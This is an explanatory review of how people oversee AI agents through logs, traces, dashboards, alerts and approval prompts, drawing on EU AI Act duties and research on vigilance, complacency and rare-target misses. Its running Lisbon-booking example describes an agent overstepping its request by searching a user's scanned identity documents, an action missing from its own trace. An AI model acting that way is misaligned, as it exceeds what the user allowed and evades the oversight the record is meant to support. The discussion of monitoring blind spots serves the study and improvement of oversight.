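# How human reviewers use logs and monitoring displays when overseeing AI systems

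## What reviewers are shown and what using it involves

Human oversight of AI means that people follow what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. They seldom observe the system directly. Instead, they read stored lists of events, dashboards with a few numbers, and requests to approve the next action. Oversight therefore depends a good deal on whether people open these records, understand them and act on them. The research is spread across fields that seldom share measures, including the psychology of automation, human-computer interaction, computer security and the newer study of AI agents. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools.

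Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel for less than £600, with free cancellation. Ten minutes later the user has a two-line final answer with the dates and a price of £540. The agent also left a forty-step trace of the searches it ran, the pages it opened, the forms it filled in and its comments in between. It showed the user one approval prompt, at step 34, when it stopped to ask permission to pay £540 to a booking site, and the user pressed Allow.

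Two things went wrong during the task. The hotel rate does not allow cancellation, a condition stated halfway down the page text stored at step 19. At step 22, the agent ran a short script to complete the passenger form, and the script searched a folder of the user's scanned documents for a passport number. The user had not asked for that search, so it was an overreach, meaning an action that goes beyond the request. The trace has one line for the script and one for its output, but the folder does not appear anywhere in it.

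### The records and what they leave out

The users here are reviewers, people who read logs, traces, displays or prompts to oversee a system. They work with a few types of record, which differ mainly in when people read them. Monitoring displays, which include dashboards and alerts, are screens that show a system's current state or recent behaviour.

| Record | When people read it | What it leaves out |
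|---|---|---|
| Log: a stored, time-ordered record of what a system did | Afterwards, often once something has already gone wrong | Whatever the designers did not choose to record, usually including reasons |
| Trace: the record of one agent's run, with its steps, tool calls, results and commentary | Mostly afterwards, though some products show it live | What happened inside the programs that the agent started |
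| Dashboard: a display of current state or recent totals | During operation | The single case behind an average |
| Alert: a message that appears when a value crosses a limit | During operation or just after | Everything below the limit, and often the context |
| Approval prompt: a request to allow or refuse an agent's next action | Before the action | The steps that led to the request and the ones still to come |

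The trace is a record that the agent keeps about itself, and its forty steps can make it look more complete than it is. *AgentSpy* (2026), which presents a tool for observing agents from the operating system's side, points out that the smallest unit in such a record is a single action. When the agent hands work to a helper script, the record does not show what the script does. The tool instead records the programs that start, the files they access and the outside computers they contact, whether the agent acted directly or through a script. This record would include the folder of scans, but it would probably be much longer than the trace, and a list of opened files does not explain what the agent was trying to do.

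The approval prompt, by contrast, is short and appears at the one moment when the user can refuse an action without losing anything, but it covers only a small part of the run. Designers have to choose which actions need approval. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, mentions spending limits and filters that ask for approval when an action would change something in the outside world. Both apply to a payment, so the user saw a prompt at step 34. Opening a web page changes nothing in the outside world, so no prompt appeared at step 19, although the booking went wrong there. The proceedings also call for automated classifiers that judge an agent's single actions and the full sequence of its behaviour, which a person who sees only the prompt can't judge.

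### Who the reviewers are

End users are the largest group of reviewers and the least prepared. Developers read logs and traces to find out why their software failed. Organisations assign staff to oversee particular systems. For example, a radiologist may check AI-generated scan reports, or a recruiter may check a ranking of applicants. Safety staff, inside or outside AI companies, read traces for signs that a system misbehaves in ways its users might never report.

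Reviewers look at different stretches of time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts a single output before it does harm. In systemic oversight, developers examine many cases together and may retrain the system. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces law or contract. One person can fill several roles. A radiologist who overrides a report and then tells the developers about a pattern of similar errors has taken part in both real-time and systemic oversight.

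Reviewers can be experts in a subject without being experts in the AI system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the oversight role usually falls to domain experts, who can judge the output, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Here, a non-specialist reviewer is one without professional training in how the AI system or its software works, which includes most radiologists and recruiters. This definition matters when reading the research because many of the "users" studied are programmers or employees of technology firms, who can read a trace in a way that someone booking a holiday can't.

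### What European law asks for

Oversight is becoming a legal duty for some of these reviewers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk and divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended parts of the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text.

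Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, support the provider's monitoring once the product is on the market, and let the deployer monitor operation. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 normally requires two such people to confirm the identification separately before the deployer acts on it.

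Article 14 requires high-risk systems in general to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider must enable the people assigned to oversee a system to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

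Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system on the basis of its instructions for use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, as providers must under Article 19. The amendment did not change these duties. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which predates the amendment, matches the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

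These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product legislation in Annex I. The dates changed because technical standards and national authorities were late, according to Recital 40 of the amending law, on EUR-Lex. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The same law softened a duty relevant to reviewers' skills. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development.

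These articles require that a log exist and that the person assigned to oversight be competent and able to do the job. They don't specify how often anyone must open the log, or how a deployer should find out whether its overseers would notice a problem in it. The requirements more or less presuppose that they would, but that is an empirical question. The Commission's guidelines on applying these articles, which the amended Act provides for, could fill some of the gap.

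The Act's oversight duties don't apply to the user with the Lisbon booking, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg says that private end users have no duty of oversight under the Act. These users are the largest group of reviewers, and any checking they do is voluntary. Lauber-Rönsberg also lists how to implement human oversight of more autonomous agents as an open question.

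### Five steps from record to action

To use a record, a reviewer has to open it, attend to the right part, detect the cue, interpret it and act. For the hotel booking, this means expanding the trace, getting to step 19, noticing the line about cancellation in a page of booking conditions, realising that it contradicts the request, and then refusing the payment or cancelling the room. An approval prompt removes only the first step, because it appears automatically and blocks the agent until somebody answers. A click on Allow looks the same in the data whether the user read the request and agreed or read nothing.

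Reviewers have limited attention even when they know the subject and have the material in front of them. In four co-design workshops, Faas and colleagues asked small groups of experts from psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to review two exercises with 41 answers each, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to be weak. The workshops were meant to collect experiences and design ideas, so they didn't measure how many grading errors each approach would have caught. The results do suggest that reviewers who are told to "review the outputs" have to invent their own method.

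A reviewer may notice that the agent ran a script but be unable to interpret this without knowing whether it is normal. Background on the agent would help, but often none is public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related fields. Only four of the agents had safety evaluations specific to the agent.

Studies measure different steps, and this is the main reason why their percentages cannot be pooled. Take some invented figures. Of all users, 40% open the trace; half of those reach step 19; 60% of those notice the cancellation line; 80% of those see that it matters; and 75% of those do something about it. The share of users who catch the problem and act is then

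0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. A company that counts clicks on "show steps" would report 40%. An experimenter who seats participants in front of step 19 and asks whether anything is wrong would report something like 60%. Both figures would be correct, and neither is close to 7%.

Multiplying figures from separate studies is also an unreliable way to estimate the whole chain, because each figure depends on the steps before it. People who open a trace unprompted are probably more careful or more technical than participants whom an experimenter has told to read it. The outcome of one review also affects the next, because someone who has never found anything in a trace has less reason to open another.

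### Hits, false alarms and the willingness to flag

Most experiments focus on detection and use measures from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that treats watching for problems as a choice between two answers under uncertainty. For example, experimenters might plant a problem in each of 100 traces out of 200, then have a reviewer flag or pass each trace.

| | Trace with a real problem (100) | Harmless trace (100) |
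|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | Hit: 77 | False alarm: 23 |
| Reviewer passes it | Miss: 23 | Correct pass: 77 |

The hit rate is the share of real problems that the reviewer catches, here 77%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags, here 23%. The base rate is the share of reviewed cases that are real problems. It is 50% in this test, far higher than in most real-world settings. When problems are rare, most of the cases that even a good reviewer flags will be harmless.

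A hit rate on its own says little, since a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. What one would like to separate is the ability to tell problem cases from harmless ones and the willingness to flag. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. The idea is that every trace gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, that harmless and problem traces produce two overlapping bell curves of such impressions, and that d′ is the distance between the peaks. (The simple formula assumes that the curves have the same width, which real data do not always respect.) Willingness to flag is the point on the scale above which the reviewer raises a hand.

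The reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 1.5, as does a stricter one who flags only blatant cases (50% hits, 7% false alarms) and a more suspicious one who flags more readily (93% hits, 50% false alarms). All three are equally good at telling the traces apart. If a new interface moves people from 50% to 93% hits, it may have improved their ability to tell traces apart or only made them more suspicious, and the false alarm rate is needed to determine which. Greater suspicion is sometimes useful, for instance when a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary check. But it doesn't make reviewers better at telling traces apart, and a warning label could produce it with less effort than a new interface.

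Computing a hit rate requires knowing how many real problems there were. Experimenters know this because they planted the problems. An organisation reviewing its own system usually knows only about the cases its reviewers flagged and the misses that later caused visible trouble, so a hit rate from deployment is often a guess that tends to be too high.

### Preconditions for monitoring and intervention

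Gaube and colleagues' framework, which grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, is also based on the view of monitoring as signal detection. It describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk against their goals, decide, intervene, and monitor the result. The framework sets three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention, and any of the five can go unmet in the Lisbon booking.

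The cue first has to be available to reviewers. The search through the scanned documents fails at this step because the cue is not in the record, so careful reading would not help. Next, reviewers have to be able to detect the cue, which depends on the display's layout, time and training as well as attention. The cancellation line was available but nearly undetectable. Then reviewers have to interpret the cue correctly. The framework recommends clear standards for what counts as a problem, and feedback on past outcomes. Such feedback is hard to get for an end user who may never learn that the script opened the folder.

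For intervention, the paper distinguishes a person's capability from the feasibility of the action. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. Feasibility covers whether a useful action is still possible without unacceptable downsides. Before step 34, the user could refuse the payment with one click. An hour later, the user has the same authority and understands the situation better after reading the trace, but the room is paid for and the rate does not allow cancellation. This is one reason why when people read a record matters as much as what it contains. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

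The framework orders the possible failures well, but it has no separate place for the first of the five steps. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity by people whom an organisation has designated and trained, so it can largely be assumed that somebody is looking. For end users, that is the least safe assumption. The evidence for the framework is also thin so far. It has been turned into a template and filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. Finding that risk on paper is useful, but it does not show that organisations using the template catch more errors.

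Even when an organisation has assigned a reviewer and the cues are on the screen, the reviewer has to keep looking. The framework lists long periods of passive monitoring among the tasks people are poorly suited to. Researchers have studied two related problems in automation for decades. One is the vigilance decrement, in which people become less likely to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. The other is complacency, in which people check automation less than its actual failure rate warrants.

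## Laboratory and simulator studies of people watching automation

In the 1940s, psychologists began to measure how people watch for rare events, after the Royal Air Force asked why its radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth replaced the radar screen with the clock test, in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps. Observers watched it for two hours and had to press a key whenever the pointer took an occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and kept falling more slowly until the end, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

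The double step was as easy to see in the second hour as in the first, and an interruption such as a telephone call could restore detection for a while, so tired eyes do not explain the decline well. Some researchers think that watching a dull display takes effort and depletes the capacity for attention, while others think the mind simply wanders. Observers also learn how rare signals are and may become less willing to report one. Signal detection theory can partly separate these explanations, because unwillingness to report leaves d′ unchanged, while failing attention should lower it. Both seem to happen, in proportions that vary with the task. Later experimenters found the same decline in work closer to AI oversight, including intrusion detection on computer networks, partly automated train driving and industrial process control.

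### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains what this means for people who work alongside machines. In her account, designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, often because they consider the human operator unreliable. The operator is left mostly with watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Mackworth's results suggest that nobody can watch a nearly eventless display well for much more than half an hour. Taking over requires practised skill and an up-to-date picture of the situation, and the operator loses both by no longer doing the work. An alarm could monitor the machine instead, but somebody would still have to notice if the alarm failed.

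Bainbridge's argument implies that better automation can make the operator worse at the remaining task. A user who has let an agent make every hotel booking for a year has also stopped reading the booking conditions, and may have forgotten that the cheapest rates often can't be cancelled. She reasoned mainly from industrial control rooms and ran no experiment for the paper. Experiments testing whether people stop checking a machine that works came about a decade later.

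### Automation that mostly works

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested 24 adults aged 19 to 43 on a computer flight simulation after ten minutes of practice. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks while the computer monitored four gauges. When a pointer drifted off centre, the computer normally lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it failed to react and a green OK light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

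Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant condition, the computer caught the same number in every block, 14 (87.5%) for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for the others. In the variable condition, it switched between those two levels every block. Participants' detection rates did not differ significantly between conditions in the first block, but they did in the other eleven. After the fourth block, participants in the variable condition caught more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while detection stayed low in the constant condition. In the last 20 minutes, the computer caught no faults. Participants in the constant condition then improved, but never reached the level of those in the variable condition.

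The groups had been about equally good at the gauges under manual control, and they did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the better monitors had not detected more failures by neglecting other tasks. Parasuraman's team explained the gap with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and confirm that view each time the device behaves the same way. People have no chance to settle on such a view when the automation keeps changing.

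Within the constant condition, people whose computer missed seven faults per block did not detect a significantly larger share of those faults than people whose computer missed two. The subgroups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, the result is hard to explain by trust alone, because people monitored poorly even when their computer missed nearly half the faults and gave them little reason to trust it.

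Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with a total of 40 participants. Constant reliability made participants worse at catching automation failures, but only after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, everyone caught failures very efficiently and the disadvantage disappeared. Boredom is therefore a poor explanation for the misses, which happened when participants had two other tasks that also needed their attention. Mackworth's observers, by contrast, had too little to do. A person who starts an agent and turns to other work is probably more like Parasuraman's participants.

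Even people who have agreed to supervise automation may miss much of its odd behaviour. In a companion experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time for three groups of six young adults. They planted small oddities in the automated behaviour, such as a slow drift of the target. The participants reported 50% of the oddities in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task, which was the most complicated.

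### When checking is worth the trouble

Looking at the gauges less may have been a reasonable way for participants in the gauge experiment to divide their attention, rather than a sign of complacency. The experimenters told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, although they added that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to supervise it. A fault that went undetected corrected itself after ten seconds and had no further consequence in the simulation.

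Engineers had long treated looking as something with a price. Baron and Kleinman, in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, modelled an operator who controls several variables at once and must divide time among instruments, and their analysis includes explicit costs of sampling. For a single check, the idea comes down to an inequality. Checking pays if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that there is a problem, d is the chance that the check catches it in time, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and c is the cost of the check.

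Suppose the agent that booked the Lisbon trip makes a costly mistake in 2% of bookings, a user who reads the trace before paying would catch half of these, and each uncaught mistake costs £300. Reading the trace is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × £300 = £3 per booking. If reading takes ten minutes and the user values an hour at £15, the check costs £2.50, so it is barely worth doing. If the agent errs in only 1% of bookings, the check is worth £1.50 and the user is better off skipping it. The chance of catching a mistake matters as much as the chance that there is one. At the original 2%, a user who would catch only one mistake in ten gains 60p from ten minutes of reading, so on this account it is reasonable to skip a trace that is too hard to read.

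So a careful person would sometimes choose to check less. This becomes an error when the person has one of the quantities wrong, and p is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the user has made 100 bookings without noticing any trouble. If the true failure rate were 3%, a run of 100 clean bookings would still happen about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the record does not firmly rule out 3%. At that rate each check is worth £4.50 and the user should keep reading. The user would also have counted any unnoticed failure as a success, such as the agent's search through the folder of scanned documents.

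The failure rate can also change. A participant in the gauge experiment who settled on a level of checking during the first 100 minutes had the wrong level for the last 20, when the computer failed completely. Software agents also change whenever a company replaces the underlying model. Checking also helps the user estimate p, a benefit the inequality leaves out, so early checks on a new or altered system are more useful than later ones.

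How much checking is enough depends on whose losses are counted. A recruiter who skims an AI ranking saves time, while a wrongly rejected applicant bears most of the harm. It would be odd to call the recruiter's light checking a failure of attention, since it may serve the recruiter's own interests even if it is far too little for everyone else.

### The dispute over complacency

Researchers can't judge whether someone is complacent without a benchmark for how much checking the real failure rate warrants, and much of the research has none. NASA's incident reporting system used "complacency" to mean self-satisfaction that leads to poor vigilance because of an unjustified belief that all is well. Parasuraman and colleagues conceded in their 1992 report that the term was poorly defined.

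The psychologist Neville Moray went furthest in arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time, so even someone who monitors perfectly will miss some events. To show complacency, researchers must work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected on other grounds, arguing that complacency is a folk explanation that renames the missed failure without explaining its cause.

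*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes up Moray's challenge for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best pattern of looking was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When the modellers applied this benchmark to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, when complacency should have made them less efficient.

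The model's first result is hard to reconcile with the inequality above, in which a higher failure rate justifies more checking, so much depends on how one sets up the costs. The result would explain why participants with the bad computer monitored no better than those with the good one, but not why participants whose computer varied in reliability did so much better than either group. "Complacency" seems useful as a name for a measured shortfall against a stated benchmark, but nearly useless as an explanation of a particular miss. An accident report that gives it as the cause leaves open whether the operator had any reason to look.

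### Looking at a display without understanding it

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and air traffic controllers, described what they need to get from looking in a three-level theory of situation awareness. A person perceives the relevant facts, understands what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. The first two levels match the steps of detecting and interpreting a cue. In the hotel booking, projection would mean foreseeing that a change of plans will now cost the price of the room. Each level depends on the one below it, and a person can fail at any of them with the display in full view.

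Even experienced airline pilots can miss or misunderstand what their automation is doing. An autopilot has many modes, such as climbing to a set altitude or holding a descent path, and it can switch between them without a command from the pilot. Short labels on the display show the current mode. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) had 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, with several difficult events involving the automation, while equipment recorded where they looked. The pilots watched basic flight values much more than the mode labels. They often failed to verify a mode they had just selected, and often failed to notice when the autopilot changed mode by itself. In other cases they noticed a label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

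The researchers attributed these failures partly to displays that made the automation's state hard to see and partly to gaps in the pilots' knowledge of the more complex modes. Looking more carefully would have helped the pilots notice changes they missed, but it would have done little when they saw a label and misinterpreted it. The pilots were professionals with years of training on the system they were watching. Non-specialist reviewers start with far less knowledge of an agent's normal behaviour, though a cockpit study cannot show how much worse they would do.

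The pilots chose to watch speed and altitude, which show what the aircraft is doing now, more than the mode labels, which show what the automation is set to do. Someone who reads an agent's final answer and skips the trace makes a similar choice, usually for the same reason, which is that the outcome is easier to read and is normally fine.

*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that a pilot may look at an indication without taking it in, and may also know things without having looked at them. An experimenter who wants to measure awareness therefore needs evidence besides eye tracking, such as what the pilot reports or does with the controls. The same caution applies to software that records whether a reviewer opened a trace or how long it stayed on the screen.

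### Missing what is rare

A stored trace remains available for review, unlike the signals on Mackworth's dial. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments, in which the signal soon vanishes, and medical screening, in which an expert can study the image for as long as needed. Cancers are rare in screening, at about three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America, but one might hope that rarity matters less when the image remains available.

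*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested the effect of rarity alone. Observers searched cluttered pictures for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare. In a later experiment by Wolfe's group with realistic X-ray images of baggage, observers missed 46% of targets when targets were rare.

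When targets are rare, searchers seem to give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer, and both hits and false alarms fell.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff proposed a less worrying cause. Twenty young adults at Duke University each searched 1,400 displays for tools. The experimenters warned them that tools would be rare and told them not to answer "absent" automatically. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

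| Displays that contained a tool | Misses without correction | Misses with correction | False alarms without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% | 0.06% |

Without the correction key, the earlier effect came back almost exactly. With it, the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool just after pressing the key for the usual answer. The averages in the columns without correction give a d′ of about 3.7 in all three rows. By that measure, the observers could tell tools from other objects equally well throughout and only became less willing to report one. The estimate is rough because the 0.06% is only about six false alarms among ten people.

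Wolfe's group had tried to slow people down by penalising very fast answers. People took longer but still missed many rare targets, which is hard to explain if the misses were only motor errors. Fleck and Mitroff replied that monitoring one's own speed adds a second task. Nearly two decades later, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn and cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport security staff and drivers. The airport evidence, from *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), shows that professional training does not remove the effect.

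Some studies have failed to replicate the rare-target effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no higher miss rate for rarer lesions, even among novices, although errors were so few that the task may have been too easy to show one. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study by David Gur and colleagues in which prevalence had no significant effect on readers' accuracy. They note that a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, compared with less than three seconds per display in their own experiment. The effect is well established for fast, repetitive decisions but less certain for slow, careful reading. Reviewing an agent's trace could be either, depending on how many traces the reviewer has to get through.

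People may also adjust to how often each kind of target appears, not just to how often targets appear overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared in less than 0.15% of searches. Players found those 30 items 27% of the time, against 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment because some items may simply be harder to see. If the effect carries over to AI logs, reviewers who see some problem in one trace in fifty could still miss a search through a user's identity documents that appears in one trace in several thousand.

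The payoff account predicts that people will look harder for rare things that matter more, and to a degree they do. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others improved the detection of rare ones, compared with equal rewards. When reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger influence. People apparently consider the stakes but give them less weight than the payoff account predicts.

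Tools and tumours have fairly fixed definitions, but deciding what counts as an overreach often takes judgement. When a category is vague and clear examples become scarce, people sometimes widen their idea of what counts as a target instead of missing more targets, a pattern called prevalence-induced concept change. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines whether feedback on past answers helps determine which pattern appears. A reviewer who has seen only harmless traces all week might miss a bad one or start to flag trivial ones, and the experiments do not yet make clear which to expect.

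### Alarms that are sometimes wrong

One response to these misses is to have a machine watch and call a person when something looks wrong. The computer in the gauge experiment was in effect such an alarm, and it showed a reassuring green light when it failed. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people do better without a diagnostic aid once its reliability falls below about 70%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which draws on their review, puts the threshold at about 75%, or a sensitivity (d′) of 1.35, which is that of an alarm with a 75% hit rate and a 25% false-alarm rate.

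Above the threshold, people usually do better with the aid than alone, though often worse than if they had followed it every time. Below the threshold, they rely on the aid less but still use it, even when they would do better to ignore it. How much people rely on the aid also depends on how obvious its errors are.

False alarms and missed events affect people differently. People learn to respond slowly, or not at all, to an alarm that often sounds for nothing. If an alarm often misses real events, they can't safely relax while it is silent, so they have to keep checking the raw information and lose much of the alarm's benefit. A single reliability figure doesn't show which error is more common.

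The threshold of 70 or 75% is also a poor guide to how good a monitor has to be when problems are rare, because it doesn't account for how common problems are. Suppose a monitor screens 1,000 agent runs, of which 10 contain a real problem. If it catches 75% of the problems and wrongly flags 25% of the other runs, it raises about 255 alarms, of which seven or eight are real. The person who reviews those alarms may then also be searching for rare targets. Even a monitor that catches 99% of the problems and wrongly flags only 1% of the other runs raises one false alarm for every real one (9.9 of each).

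### What simulators cannot show

Experimenters make failures frequent so that they have enough to measure. A computer that misses one fault in eight is unreliable by aviation standards, and Parasuraman and colleagues could only suggest that their result would extend to automation that works at least 99% of the time. Testing this directly takes a long time. If the computer missed one fault in a thousand, a participant who saw 16 faults every ten minutes would need more than ten hours, on average, to encounter a single miss. Laboratory results therefore apply best to systems that fail often, and operators of reliable systems may behave differently after a year without incident.

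Participants also know that somebody is watching them and that something will probably go wrong, which ought to make them more alert than they would be at work. But mistakes in a simulator don't lose money or crash real aircraft, so participants have less reason to care. These two biases may not cancel out, and their balance surely varies between experiments.

Most experiments also test people one at a time, while much real monitoring is shared. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, notes that researchers had mostly studied the pilot who is flying and largely neglected the second pilot, whose job is to monitor. Jarvis collected eye-tracking data from 17 complete Boeing 737 crews. Experiments on single participants cannot show whether a second person catches what the first misses or looks less because the first is looking.

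The materials in these studies also differ greatly from AI traces. A pointer out of position is by definition a problem, and a participant can learn to recognise it in minutes. Whether an agent was entitled to open a folder depends on what the user asked for and what the task required, and a reviewer can't determine that from the line in the trace alone, however closely they read it. Each check also takes longer, because reading is slower than glancing at a dial.

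In all of these experiments, a researcher switched on the display and told the participants what to look for, so the results do not show whether people would choose to open a record at all.

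## Experiments on displays and routines meant to improve monitoring

Researchers have tried to correct these weaknesses by changing which cases reviewers see, what the display shows, or what reviewers must do before accepting a machine's answer. Most of these experiments involved airports, control rooms and decision aids rather than AI agents.

### Planting test cases

Baggage screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports show them fictional ones. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener flags the bag, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. The system also gives the employer a true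 hit rate for the planted threats, which ordinary review records can't supply.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested planted cases on Michigan State University students, who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. In the first experiment, 102 students each completed two blocks, with the order varied between students. One block had 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The other had the same mix plus 50 extra displays that came with feedback. Half the students saw the extra displays one at a time throughout the block, and the other half saw them in one batch in the middle. Both arrangements raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed at about 2% or less. Students also took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no T.

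A later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets used eye tracking to find out what had changed. The hit rate rose from 68% to 76%, although students looked at no more items than before. They looked first at items that resembled the target planted most often, and they less often failed to look at a target at all. This suggests that the gain came from looking in better places rather than from greater willingness to report a target. False alarms were too rare to settle the question without eye tracking. If the false alarm rate started at 1%, greater willingness alone would have raised it only to about 2%.

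When all the planted cases contained one target, students got no better at finding the other. So a company that plants only payment errors in its reviewers' queue should not expect them to get better at noticing searches through private documents. Planted cases helped even without feedback, at least for the target planted most often. Feedback may have extended the gain to the other target, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

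Planting cases also adds a lot to reviewers' workload. In the first experiment, the scattered cases made up a sixth of all displays and raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% where real problems are very rare, an organisation would have to plant about one case for every three real cases reviewed. Nobody has shown how far that ratio can fall before the benefit disappears.

Evidence from airports is encouraging but hard to check. The same paper cites research that found higher detection rates at airports with threat image projection than at airports without it. Screeners in that research also found the work more engaging. However, airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways that could affect detection, and the United States keeps its performance data secret.

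Several simpler ideas have failed. Showing searchers which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Filming them improved detection overall but did not reduce their tendency to miss targets more often when targets were rare. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target removed this tendency, but it meant they picked an item in every display, including displays with no target. When they then had to decide whether the item was a real target, the tendency returned.

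### Alarms that show how likely a problem is

An ordinary alarm reduces a continuous measure of suspicion to yes or no. A likelihood alarm shows more levels, for example amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one. It is meant to help people decide which alarms to check first.

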